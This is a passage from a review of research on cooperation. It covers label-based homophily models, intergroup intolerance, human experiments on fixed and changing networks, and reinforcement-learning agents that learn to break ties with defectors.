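$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{\sigma+1}{\sigma-1}.$$

When strategy changes are very rare ($\mu$ close to 0) and one label changes per generation ($\nu = 1$), $\sigma = (5M+3)/(2M+6)$ for $M$ labels. This is 1.3 for two labels, 2.04 for ten and 2.5 for an unlimited number, and the corresponding critical ratios are 7.7, 2.9 and 2.3. The next table gives the ratios for other rates of label change.

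| Label changes per generation | 2 labels | 10 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 104 | 12.5 | 1.01 |

On a large fixed network with death-birth updating, the critical ratio is the number of neighbours. Ten labels with one change per generation therefore promote cooperation as much as a fixed network where everyone has about three neighbours, even though agents here may play with half the population. The comparison holds for the stag hunt too. When two stag hunters get 2 each, stag hunting prevails in this population as long as hare hunting yields no more than 1.34.

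More labels help because they make accidental matches rarer, and agents who match by accident are no more likely than strangers to have the same strategy. If $\nu = 1$ and we ignore the effect of payoffs, half of all pairs of agents have the same label because they descend from a common ancestor with no label change on either side. The other half match only by chance, with probability $1/M$. Accidental matches therefore make up a third of all matches with two labels, one in eleven with ten labels, and none with an unlimited number.

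The same reasoning explains why the ratio rises at both ends of the column for ten labels. If labels hardly ever change, nearly everyone has the same label and the population is close to well-mixed. If they change very fast, most matches are accidental. With unlimited labels there are no accidental matches, so faster change always helps.

Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, proves that when traits change in small steps, the critical ratio also grows without limit as changes become very rare or very frequent. The best rate therefore lies in between, whereas on the endless line very frequent changes did no harm. In Kroumi's model each trait has several coordinates, such as the time of day when an animal is active, and each coordinate wraps around like a clock. Cooperators help an agent at trait distance $d$ with probability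 $e^{-\alpha d}$. At $\alpha = 1$, they help an agent one step away 37% of the time and an agent two steps away 14% of the time. Stricter discrimination and additional coordinates lower the critical ratio.

Strategy changes weaken the effect of labels in all these models. With ten labels and $\nu = 1$, one strategy change per generation raises the critical ratio in Chen and colleagues' model from 2.9 to 4.3. They also report that more strategy changes increase the average level of cooperation in harsh prisoner's dilemmas. Selection still works against cooperation there, but new strategies are random, so they pull the average up towards one half.

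The exact results also assume weak selection, and the resulting preference for cooperation can be tiny. In one set of simulations with 20 possible levels of cooperation, each level's share stayed between about 4.8% and 5.2%, compared with the 5% expected without selection.

### Whom agents copy, and what

In the earlier example, two labels are equally common, and 80% of agents with the first label cooperate, compared with 20% of those with the second. At $b=3$ and $c=1$, the average payoffs per partner are as follows.

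| | First label | Second label | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.04 |
| Defectors | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Cooperators do worse than defectors under each label, and are ahead overall only because most of them have the label under which everybody does well. Cooperation can therefore spread if agents compare themselves with the whole population, but it declines in both groups if they compare themselves only with agents who share their label. Chen and colleagues' result depends on agents playing only within their own label but copying across all labels.

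It also matters that offspring inherit the label together with the strategy. If agents instead kept their labels for life and copied only strategies, from anyone, cooperation would spread to agents with the second label and defection to agents with the first. The two groups would soon have similar shares of cooperators, and a label would no longer indicate an agent's strategy.

These models therefore fit genes well, and perhaps slang or fashion, which people may pick up from someone along with other habits. They are a much worse fit for labels that people can't easily change, such as ethnicity or a native accent, where something other than joint inheritance has to keep label and behaviour correlated.

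### Several traits at once

Real agents differ in more than one way, and may play with one set of partners because they share a language and with another because they share a profession. Chen and colleagues give each agent two traits, each with its own game and its own layer of partners, and let the payoffs from both layers determine who reproduces. Under weak selection the layers don't affect each other, and each has its own condition, with its own payoffs and $\sigma$.

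The critical ratio depends on how many labels each agent can take. Suppose the second trait has ten labels, but the first trait restricts each agent to three of them. If the traits change separately, the second layer behaves as if it had only three labels. With the rates used above, its critical ratio is 5.0 instead of 2.9.

Chen and colleagues also merged the two layers into one. If agents play only with partners who match them on both traits, cooperation does at least as well as it does on the better of the two separate layers. If a match on either trait is enough, cooperation does worse than on the layer with more labels, because agents have more partners who are not close relatives.

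The layers are no longer independent when selection is stronger. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma was lower when agents also played a second game on another layer, whether that game was another prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game.

A different kind of model suggests that similarity speeds up cooperation. In *Quantifying the Role of Homophily in Human Cooperation* (2015), Di Stefano, Scatà and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with ties in three fixed scale-free networks. They multiplied the strength of each tie by $1/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two agents. When agents were more alike, cooperation spread faster and formed larger groups. But making agents more alike in this model also strengthens their ties, and Di Stefano and colleagues attribute the slower spread among less similar agents to their tendency not to interact. The comparison therefore can't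 separate the effect of choosing similar partners from the effect of having more contact of any kind.

### Does homophily itself evolve?

All these models assume that agents prefer partners with their own label. Many animals do, and so do some language models, as a later section describes. *The Evolution of Homophily* (Fu, Nowak and colleagues, 2012) estimated this preference from observed social ties, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means an agent seeks only its own kind. The preference for the same sex was 0.60 in dolphins, 0.66 in zebras and 0.68 in American adults.

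They then asked how such a preference could arise. In their model, each agent has one of $M$ labels and a probability $p$ of looking for its own kind. Otherwise it looks for a partner with a different label. Two agents who meet interact only if both are looking for what the other is. An interaction pays $a$ to each if their labels match and $b'$ if they differ, and nothing happens when either refuses. Preferences and labels both evolve, again with population-wide copying. On average, agents come to prefer their own kind if $a > Kb'$, where

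$$K = \frac{\nu(\mu+\nu+2)(M-1)}{\nu(\mu+\nu+2)+(\mu+2\nu+3)M}.$$

At $\mu$ close to 0 and $\nu=1$, $K$ is 0.23 for two labels, 0.51 for ten and 0.6 for an unlimited number. Homophily can therefore evolve even where partners of one's own kind are worth only half as much as others. This happens because a common label makes matching partners easy to find, and homophilic agents make common labels even more common. In the long run, one label dominates at a time, and occasionally another quickly replaces it.

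Having more labels makes cooperation easier but homophily harder to establish. Once agents play only with their own kind, going from two labels to ten lowers the ratio needed for cooperation from 7.7 to 2.9. But it also more than doubles the relative payoff agents need before they develop a preference for their own kind. A population with few labels may therefore become homophilic easily but gain little from it.

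Ramazi, Cao and Weissing, in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily* (2016), doubt that homophily evolves so easily. They note that the effect in the 2012 model is very small, with an average preference of 0.51 or 0.52 in many cases. They also object that agents in the model's main version have to turn down some partners. Accepting everyone ought to do best in this model, because every interaction gives a positive payoff and every refusal gives none.

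They tested this in simulations of 1,000 agents with ten labels. When agents could only be purely homophilic or purely heterophilic (seeking only different labels), homophily usually won only if the payoff from a match was more than about seven times the payoff from a mismatch. When a third type accepted everyone, homophily disappeared wherever matches had a lower payoff than mismatches. Where matches had a higher payoff, one label eventually took over. Homophilic agents then survived alongside those who accepted everyone, but only because there were no agents with other labels left to refuse.

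In a third version, agents had separate tendencies to accept their own kind ($p$) and others ($q$). In the long run they accepted everyone they met. But if matches had lower payoffs, the agents first went through a long period of homophily, even though this is the case where one would least expect it.

1. A common label has an advantage only if its carriers strongly prefer each other, with $p/q$ above $\sqrt{b'/a}$. When matches pay less than mismatches, this requires a large difference between $p$ and $q$.
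2. When a mutation produces such a preference among the carriers of a fairly common label, the label and the preference spread together until everyone has that label.
3. With no other labels around, $q$ has no effect on payoffs and changes only by chance. In a simulation where matches paid half as much as mismatches, this lasted for thousands of generations.
4. Once $q$ happens to rise above $\sqrt{a/b'}$, about 0.7 in this case, agents with rare labels do better than others. Diversity returns, and agents soon accept everyone.

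For most of this period, the agents had a preference they could not act on. Ramazi and colleagues point out that this preference would disappear if telling labels apart reduced an agent's payoff even slightly.

Their argument depends on every interaction having a positive payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector loses $c$, so refusing some partners can be better than accepting all. Ramazi and colleagues suggest that homophily may have evolved to solve coordination problems, where similar agents find it easier to settle on the same solution.

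In *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, Nax and Rigos (2015) let agents vote to raise or lower the level of assortment, $r$, based on their latest payoffs. Assortment is by behaviour, so it doesn't depend on labels. An agent who did well with a partner of its own type tends to vote for more assortment, and one who did well with a partner of the other type tends to vote for less. The only stable outcomes are full assortment, with everyone cooperating, and no assortment.

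Whether full assortment or no assortment is harder to upset depends on the game. In a snowdrift game, full assortment is very robust if mutual cooperation gives each player more than half of what a defector gets from a cooperator. If it gives less, even cooperators who meet cooperators tend to vote against assortment. Only cooperators who meet defectors want more of it, and any increase reduces their number. In the prisoner's dilemma, either outcome can be more robust, depending on the payoffs. Nax and Rigos think the result is all-or-nothing because assortment has no maintenance cost in their model, and that adding one could produce levels in between.

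Homophily may also matter most at the start. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* studies a group dilemma in which the benefit isn't proportional to the number of cooperators. Genetic homophily lets cooperation invade. For some payoffs, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable without homophily, so cooperation survives even if homophily later disappears. This couldn't happen in the $b, c$ game, where defection always has the higher payoff when $r$ is zero. In *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, Chiang and Takahashi (2011) model agents who repay help by helping a third party. Strong homophily by behaviour secured the cooperators' advantage, but some ties between unlike agents let cooperation spread further.

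### Groups that treat each other worse

In most tag models, the agents who do well are generous only to their own group, so counting them as cooperators hides how they treat other groups. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, the typical successful agent defects whenever it meets one of another colour. García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014) point out in *Evil green beards* that agents can also use tags to withhold help in structured populations, where they might otherwise have helped everyone nearby.

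Hostility between groups can even produce a correlation between label and strategy where there was none. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu (2018), in *The Interplay of Cultural Intolerance and Action-Assortativity for the Emergence of Cooperation*, divide a population into two cultures that never change. Agents can't choose partners by culture, but they meet others who play the same strategy more often than they would by chance. When two agents of different cultures meet, each one's payoff falls by $\kappa$, which may reflect prejudice or simply the lack of a common language.

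The cost is the same whether an agent cooperates or defects, so it might seem irrelevant to that choice. But suppose everyone in one culture cooperates and everyone in the other defects. A member of the cooperating culture who starts to defect will meet more defectors, who all belong to the other culture, and will pay $\kappa$ more often. A member of the defecting culture who starts to cooperate has the same problem. With the payoffs $b$ and $c$ and assortment $r$, neither gains by switching if

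$$r(b+\kappa) > c > r(b-\kappa).$$

Take $b=3$ and $c=1$. If $r=0.2$ and there is no intolerance, everyone defects, because $rb$ is 0.6, which is less than $c$. When $\kappa$ exceeds 2, a state in which one culture cooperates becomes stable, so intolerance can increase cooperation. If $r=0.5$, everyone cooperates without intolerance, but one culture can defect permanently when $\kappa$ exceeds 1. If the cultures make up 60% and 40% of the population, universal cooperation stops being stable when $\kappa$ exceeds about 1.7. Members of the smaller culture can then gain by defecting together, because they meet each other more often and the majority less.

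Agents also meet others of their own culture more often than they would by chance, though nobody selects partners by culture. An observer might mistake this for a preference for similar people. Bilancini and colleagues add that sorting by culture alone would not produce the same division, because an agent couldn't then avoid the other culture by changing how it acts.

The divided state can even be better for the population as a whole. With $r=0.5$, $\kappa=4$ and the larger culture cooperating, the average payoff is 0.24, compared with 0.08 if everyone cooperated. The gain comes entirely from fewer costly meetings, and removing the cost would raise the average payoff under universal cooperation to 2. Bilancini and colleagues stress that their case for tolerating such costs applies to differences of language or custom, not to hatred.

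In a related 2017 study of coordination games, Bilancini and Boncinelli found that both the payoff-dominant and the risk-dominant convention survive when intolerance is strong, with one culture following each. A population may also split between two conventions when agents rewire by strategy, but the groups then form around the conventions, whereas here the groups exist beforehand.

Labels can also create conventions that treat the groups unequally. Rubin and O'Connor (2018) study this among scientists in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*. Two collaborators must divide the credit for their work, and each can demand a different amount depending on whether the other belongs to the same group. For example, suppose there are 10 units of credit and each collaborator asks for 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing.

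Inside a group, the natural convention is for both agents to ask for 5. Between groups, another possible convention is for one group always to ask for 6 and the other for 4. This is stable because anyone who asked for more would get nothing, and anyone who asked for less would get less. Without labels, agents couldn't follow this convention, since neither would know which of them should ask for 6.

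Rubin and O'Connor find that small minorities are more likely to end up disadvantaged. One reason is that minority members meet the other group more often than majority members do. If a minority makes up 10% of a population that mixes at random, its members have 90% of their meetings with the majority, while majority members have only 10% of theirs with the minority. The minority therefore adapts to the majority's behaviour much faster than the reverse. While demands are still unsettled, a low demand is often the safest choice, and the group that adapts faster tends to settle on it.

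When agents can also choose their collaborators, the groups tend to separate. In the example, members of the disadvantaged group get 5 from each other and 4 from outsiders, so they prefer their own group. Members of the advantaged group get 6 from outsiders and would rather work with them, but both partners must agree to collaborate. The resulting network looks homophilic, even though only the disadvantaged group prefers its own members. Separation spares that group the unequal deals, but it also ends the contact through which the two groups might have reached an equal split.

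## Experiments with people on fixed and changing networks, from 2010

Most of the models assume that agents copy neighbours who earn more, and many also assume that agents leave partners who defect. Since 2010, researchers have tested both assumptions by giving people positions in artificial networks and paying them according to their scores. The assumption about leaving defectors has held up better than the one about copying.

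### A grid and an unequal network

In the largest of these experiments, 1,229 students at 42 Spanish high schools played a prisoner's dilemma online at the same time. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 of the students on a grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 in a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. In each round, students chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got nothing.

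Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then drifted down to about 30%, with almost identical curves for the grid and the unequal network. Models in which agents copy high earners predict a lot of cooperation with these payoffs, especially on the unequal network. After 51 rounds, the researchers began to reshuffle everyone's neighbours every round, and cooperation started low and stayed low. The same students played both parts in the same order, so the second part can't show how people new to the game would behave with changing neighbours. This limitation doesn't affect the match between the grid and the unequal network.

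The students' choices help explain the match. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had just defected didn't respond this way, and may even have been less likely to cooperate when their neighbours did. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation, which Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had already found on a smaller grid. Students could see their neighbours' payoffs, but these didn't help predict what a student would do next.

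If people don't copy high earners, a successful hub has no special influence, and defectors next to a cluster of cooperators don't switch to cooperation because of the high payoffs inside it. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled the observed mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. In that model, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

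However, the experiment is a weaker test of the effect of hubs than it looks. The students saw their neighbours' payoffs per tie, so that nobody could guess how many neighbours the others had. In the simulations of Santos and Pacheco, hubs protect cooperation through their large total payoffs, which the students never saw. If they had, they might have taken more notice of a much richer neighbour.

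Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, also found that network structure made no significant difference. Their groups of 24 played a group dilemma on five fixed networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) reports that hubs mattered in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers first identified responders who strongly preferred fairness. When these people occupied the hubs, the proposers around them behaved more fairly. A responder can reject an unfair offer from one neighbour, whereas the Spanish students could not single out a defector.

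### A ring where fixed ties helped

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had mostly used payoffs under which cooperation should fail anyway. Under Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule, $b/c$ must exceed the number of neighbours, $k$, for cooperation to succeed. In Suri and Watts's experiment, for example, the ratio was effectively 2.67 and everyone had five neighbours.

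Rand and colleagues arranged people in a ring. In their first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and $b/c = 6$. Cooperation stayed high when the students kept their neighbours and declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round.

The second experiment had 1,163 online participants in groups of about 24, who played 15 rounds. The ratio $b/c$ and the number of neighbours $k$ each took the values 2, 4 and 6, giving nine combinations. In three of them the ratio exceeded $k$. Taken together, these groups settled at a stable level of cooperation, while cooperation in the other six combinations kept falling. A ratio equal to $k$ was no better at sustaining cooperation than a lower one. As in the first experiment, reshuffling made cooperation decline even when the ratio exceeded $k$.

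Cooperators also formed clusters when $b/c$ exceeded $k$. Assortment, $r$, was clearly above zero in these groups and close to zero in the others.

These results fit the rule, but they don't show that people copied successful neighbours. Even in the groups where cooperation lasted, cooperators didn't earn significantly more than defectors, so copying high earners would have helped cooperation little. Rand and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that people keep cooperating as long as they don't lose money. Cooperating with $k$ neighbours costs $kc$, and each cooperating neighbour gives back $b$, so when $b/c$ exceeds $k$, one cooperating neighbour is enough for a cooperator to come out ahead. With four neighbours and $c=10$, a cooperator pays 40. One cooperating neighbour more than covers that if $b=60$, but if $b=20$ the cooperator needs more than two to come out ahead.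 People who decide this way would follow the rule without copying anyone.

Clusters of cooperators also lasted because their members rarely switched to defection without an apparent reason. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched 5.1% of the time when $b/c$ exceeded $k$, and 14.1% otherwise. Such switches raise the $b/c$ ratio that cooperation needs. At a switching rate of 5.1%, the theory requires a ratio of 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, and all three successful combinations exceeded the required ratio.

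The Spanish experiment remains hard to explain this way. Rand and colleagues calculate that its payoffs correspond to a ratio of 5.67, well above the average number of neighbours in either network. They point out that each network had only one run, and suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. An unlucky start can affect an entire run, but it would be a coincidence if this had happened in two such different networks. They also cite an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel in which cooperation failed at a ratio of 5 with four neighbours, though its participants didn't know the payoffs. Fixed ties can sustain cooperation among people, but the positive evidence in these studies comes from small rings.

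### Leaving a partner

When people must choose one action for all their neighbours, they can't punish a defector without also hurting neighbours who cooperate. If they can cut ties, they can respond to only the defector.

*Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) compared fixed and changing networks in groups of ten. Participants played for 30 rounds, without knowing how long the game would last, and chose separately whether to cooperate or defect with each partner. If both cooperated, each earned €0.25. If only one cooperated, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10. If both defected, neither earned anything. In the changing networks, people could end a relationship after each round and then got a random new partner.

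Cooperation was significantly higher in the changing networks. Ties between two cooperators lasted much longer than mixed ties or ties between two defectors. The most cooperative people ended up in clusters, where their partners were also partners of each other, although nobody could choose a new partner or see the network as a whole.

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) varied how often people could change their ties. The experiment had about 800 volunteers, according to The Harvard Crimson (2011). The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, and people had 3.25 neighbours on average. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed, when the researchers reshuffled it, and when ties could change only occasionally, but it stayed high when ties could change often. People tended to break ties with defectors and form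 new ones with cooperators.

The two experiments' results on rewiring speed seemed to conflict. Fehl and colleagues found a clear benefit when people could change about one partner per round, while Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found none at roughly that rate. Rand and colleagues' result looked like evidence for the critical rewiring speed that appears in several models.

### Choosing a new partner

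Participants in both experiments had little control over whom they met next. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let people choose their partners. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and each player started with five neighbours and chose one action for all of them. Depending on the version of the game, players could make up to one, three or five changes to their ties after every round, every third round or every sixth round. Players could cut a tie alone, but a new tie needed the other person's consent, and a refused proposal used up one of the proposer's changes. Everyone could see the others' actions from the last five rounds.

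When players could change ties at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for much of the game, while it declined in the fixed networks. One change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly. More frequent changes raised it further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Wang and colleagues found no sign of a critical speed.

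Cooperation was also higher from the start in these games, before changes of partner could have had much effect. It then collapsed near the end, when a bad reputation no longer mattered. Agents who only copy their neighbours would show neither pattern. The players seem to have expected to lose partners if they defected, which may be why a few chances to change ties had such a large effect. They were also well practised, since only 108 people filled all the places in 94 games, and each played about 21 times on average.

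The players did less to punish defectors than most models assume. Only 10% of their tie changes were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors. The payoffs help explain this. A cooperator lost only 1 point per round from a tie to a defector but gained 4 from a new tie to a cooperator, so it made sense to use a change to add a tie.

Where players could make three or five changes per round, nearly everyone had a tie to everyone else by round 4, so there were few ties left to add. Yet in some of these games, when a few players started to defect, cooperators began to defect too instead of cutting their ties to the defectors. Cutting a tie to a defector would have saved a cooperator 1 point. Switching to defection would have gained 2 points from that defector and 3 from every partner who still cooperated, at least until the others responded.

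Wang and colleagues then ran 12 more games in which meeting a defector was more expensive.

| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 4 | 4 |
| Defecting on a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Cooperating with a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | −1 |
| Share of tie changes that were deletions | 10% | 22% |

Dropping a defector now saved more than a new cooperating partner would bring in. Cooperation rose under the new payoffs, although they could have made people more cautious about cooperating. In seven of the nine games with changing ties, it exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Towards the end, when defection began to spread, players cut ties as fast as they could. The actual payoff from a bad partnership therefore matters in a game with changing ties, as well as the ranking of the four payoffs.

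The question of speed is still open. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, report that some experiments find a threshold and others find that cooperation does best at an intermediate speed. They suspect many of these effects come from short games, since experiments usually last only tens of rounds while the theory mostly describes the long run. They also think Wang and colleagues tested too narrow a range of speeds to rule out a threshold.

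Being able to move is not enough to sustain cooperation if people can't keep others out. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty cells while they played a prisoner's dilemma. Movement had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed, then dissolved within a few rounds as the people at their edges got tired of being exploited.

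### A core of cooperators

Ahn, Yunkyu Sohn and Jung-Kyoo Choi made ties expensive and recorded which partners each type of player wanted to keep. The 150 participants played in four sessions of 35 to 40 people at Korea University in 2010. In each of 20 rounds, a player could propose to up to 20 others, and two players had a tie only if each proposed to the other. They then chose an action for each partner separately.

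Players earned 75 points each from mutual cooperation, 25 each from mutual defection, and nothing from cooperating with a defector. A player with $k$ ties also lost $4.4(k-1)^2$ points per round in two sessions and twice as much in the other two. At the lower rate, a fifth tie increases this loss by about 31 points, so it is worth having if both partners cooperate but not if both defect. The best number of cooperating partners is ten at the lower rate and five at the higher.

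Over the first 19 rounds, participants cooperated in 60% of their choices at the lower cost and 76% at the higher cost. Cooperation generally rose during the game, whereas it falls in most experiments with fixed partners. In one low-cost session it dropped from 50% to 37% in the first four rounds, then climbed to 73% by round 17. In the last round, cooperation fell to 21% on average.

The network developed a dense core of cooperators with defectors loosely attached around it. After each round, 96% of ties between two cooperators continued, compared with 21% of mixed ties and 14% of ties between two defectors. Defectors proposed more ties than cooperators but ended up with fewer. They earned more than cooperators early on and less later. Some tried to reform, but by then many cooperators had enough partners and had stopped looking for new ones.

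The records of who proposed to whom again show how this happened. The table averages the figures for rounds 1 to 19, giving each round equal weight. Here, "cooperator" means someone who cooperated with every partner in that round, and "defector" means someone who defected against every partner in that round.

| Chance of proposing again to a partner | Partner had cooperated | Partner had defected |
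|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, lower cost of ties | nearly 100% | 38% |
| Cooperator, higher cost | 99% | 43% |
| Defector, lower cost | 40% | 26% |
| Defector, higher cost | 48% | 28% |

Cooperators almost never left each other. They were less strict with defectors than "Quit-for-Tat", Ahn and colleagues' name for their behaviour, might suggest. At the lower cost, they seldom gave a defector another chance in the first six rounds, but in many later rounds they did so about half the time, probably because they had enough good partners to take the risk.

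Defectors left most of their partners, including the cooperators they had just exploited. Ahn and colleagues call this "Roving". They suggest that defectors expected their victims to reject them or to defect next time, so it was better to use their limited proposals on new people.

### Own kind, or cooperators for everyone?

Only the defectors' choices can show whether people prefer their own kind or simply prefer cooperators, because cooperators would choose cooperators either way. In Ahn and colleagues' experiment, defectors, like cooperators, were more likely to return to a cooperator than to a defector.

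Ties between two defectors were nevertheless more common than chance would produce, and became more so during the game. The proposals suggest that this resulted from exclusion, since defectors found each other while cooperators were turning them down. Without the proposals, the pattern could be mistaken for homophily. The network's overall shape also fits exclusion. Strict homophily would produce two cohesive groups, but this network was less divided into communities than random networks with the same numbers of ties, and its defectors were scattered around a single core.

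The other experiments had mostly similar results. In Fehl and colleagues' groups, ties between two defectors were short-lived. In Wang and colleagues' original games, cooperators had ties to each other more often than expected by chance, but defectors didn't. Under the modified payoffs, defectors cut ties to other defectors near the end.

In Wang and colleagues' original games, defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a tie to a defector as to a cooperator. This seems to point the other way, but a proposal reflects the chance of acceptance as well as how much the player wants the partner. A cooperator might refuse and waste the proposal, and a mutual defection tie earned them 1 point.

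Having the experimenter make the offers avoids part of this problem, because people no longer use up a limited chance when they propose a tie. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) describes such a design, in which the software picks random pairs and asks both people whether they want a tie. Zhu reports that defectors tend to accept ties to cooperators, while cooperators are reluctant to accept ties to defectors.

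Bara and colleagues show that a shared preference for cooperators is enough to produce a core and a periphery. In one of their models, agents with fixed strategies form ties with any cooperator they consider and drop any defector. The resulting tie strengths are the same as in Russell and colleagues' model, with no lasting ties between defectors. Human defectors, however, do form ties with each other, probably because they will accept a poor partner when they can't get a better one.

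The evidence therefore suggests that people rewire to avoid defectors rather than to find others who play the same strategy, at least in games where everyone earns more from a cooperator. We can't infer from it how people would choose partners in a coordination game, where both sides gain from matching. It also doesn't cover preferences for visible traits, since players in Wang and colleagues' and Ahn and colleagues' experiments saw each other only as anonymous numbers or dots.

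### Who cooperates when ties can change

People might cooperate on a changing network because they care about others and can avoid being exploited, or because they are selfish and want to keep good partners. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell tried to separate these motives in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*. They used a standard test to classify participants as prosocial or egoistic, then formed networks with only one type or half of each. Changing ties increased cooperation only among prosocial people, whether or not egoists were present. Prosocial people also had more stable relationships and earned substantially more than egoists.

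A purely strategic explanation doesn't easily explain this, since egoists should then have cooperated too. But the sudden drop in cooperation in the last rounds of the other experiments shows that concern for others isn't a sufficient explanation either. Many people may be willing to cooperate only as long as they expect their partners to, and the chance to leave makes that expectation more reasonable.

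People also seem to respond differently to their current partners when they can find better ones. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that in changing networks the behaviour of neighbours had little influence on whether defectors started cooperating, although selfishness still spread from person to person. They suggest that people start cooperating to attract new partners, even when most of their current ones defect. If so, people in a changing network can start cooperating without a cooperating neighbour to learn from, whereas in a model of copying they would need one.

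Most real networks contain some ties that people can't easily cut, such as those to relatives or colleagues. A University of Michigan summary of work by Harrell, published in *Science Advances*, reports that when people can change some of their ties, cooperation increases even in the ties they can't cut. Experiments in which every tie can change may therefore still be informative about networks where only some can.

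Other researchers have tried to influence which ties people form. Zhu describes an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which extra chances to leave neighbours increased cooperation, but encouraging ties between random cooperators and defectors reduced it. These ties harmed the cooperators more than they improved the defectors. McKee and colleagues did better with a machine-learning system that recommended ties based on each player's history. It tended to bring cooperators and defectors together early in the game and separate them later.

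Zhu looked for a simple way to identify defectors who might respond, using existing data from 1,462 people in 80 online groups. People who took longer to choose were more likely to switch in the next round. Taking about 2.7 times as long (one unit on the natural log scale) was associated with 44% higher odds of cooperating next for defectors and 24% lower odds for cooperators. Quick defectors were also more willing than slow ones to accept ties to anybody, while quick cooperators were less willing than slow ones to accept ties to defectors. A planner might therefore have more success with hesitant defectors, but the data come from an experiment about inequality in which nobody chose partners for others based on decision time.

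## AI agents that choose their partners, from 2020

In experiments with changing ties, people avoided defectors more reliably than they copied high earners. Researchers have also put two kinds of artificial agent in similar positions. Reinforcement learners start without a strategy and adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they get. Language models follow a written prompt, but their behaviour is also influenced by their training on human text. Neither has to copy its neighbours, so both help show how far the earlier results depend on copying.

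### Learning to leave defectors

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) had learning agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each agent knew everyone's last action and could choose a partner without that partner's consent. The agents learned to play tit-for-tat.

*Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) makes the task harder. Its 100 agents have many partners at once, need consent for new ties, and know nothing about strangers. Every agent starts with a tie to every other. At each step, two agents either play a prisoner's dilemma ($T=5$, $R=3$, $P=0$, $S=-1$) or decide whether to have a tie.

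| Decision | What the agent knows | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate or defect | The partner's last action | |
| Keep or break a tie | The partner's last action | Either agent can break it |
| Form a new tie | Only its own last action | Both must agree |

An agent keeps an estimate of the total reward that follows each choice in each situation. It usually makes the choice with the higher estimate but sometimes tries the other. It updates its estimates after every episode of 1,500 games. Forming or breaking a tie brings no reward in itself, so agents can judge these decisions only by the payoffs that follow.

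When the ties never changed and agents met at random, they cooperated less than 20% of the time. With one tie review per game, the whole population ended up cooperating. Averages over 200 simulations show four phases.

1. In the first 500 episodes, agents learn to defect.
2. Up to about episode 7,000, they learn to break ties with defectors and keep ties with cooperators, a rule called "out-for-tat". They also learn to accept any new tie.
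3. Up to about episode 10,000, tit-for-tat spreads quickly among agents who already use out-for-tat, and the number who always defect drops steeply.
4. After that, agents who play tit-for-tat or always cooperate gradually take over. By episode 20,000, more than 80% of agents cooperate.

Fan and colleagues explain the order in which agents learn these habits by how soon each one is rewarded. Leaving a defector, or out-for-tat, prevents losses almost immediately. Tit-for-tat is harder to learn because its benefits come later. Out-for-tat protects agents from exploitation while they learn tit-for-tat. Once enough agents play tit-for-tat, defectors earn so little that they learn to cooperate too.

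The agents learned out-for-tat, a form of defector-avoiding rewiring, rather than having it built in. Many defectors probably used it too, because it became the most common rule while about half the agents still always defected. The agents could also have learned the reverse, which is to keep defectors and leave cooperators. If defectors had done that while cooperators used out-for-tat, the rewiring would have been homophilic.

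The effect of rewiring speed was less simple than in the models with copying.

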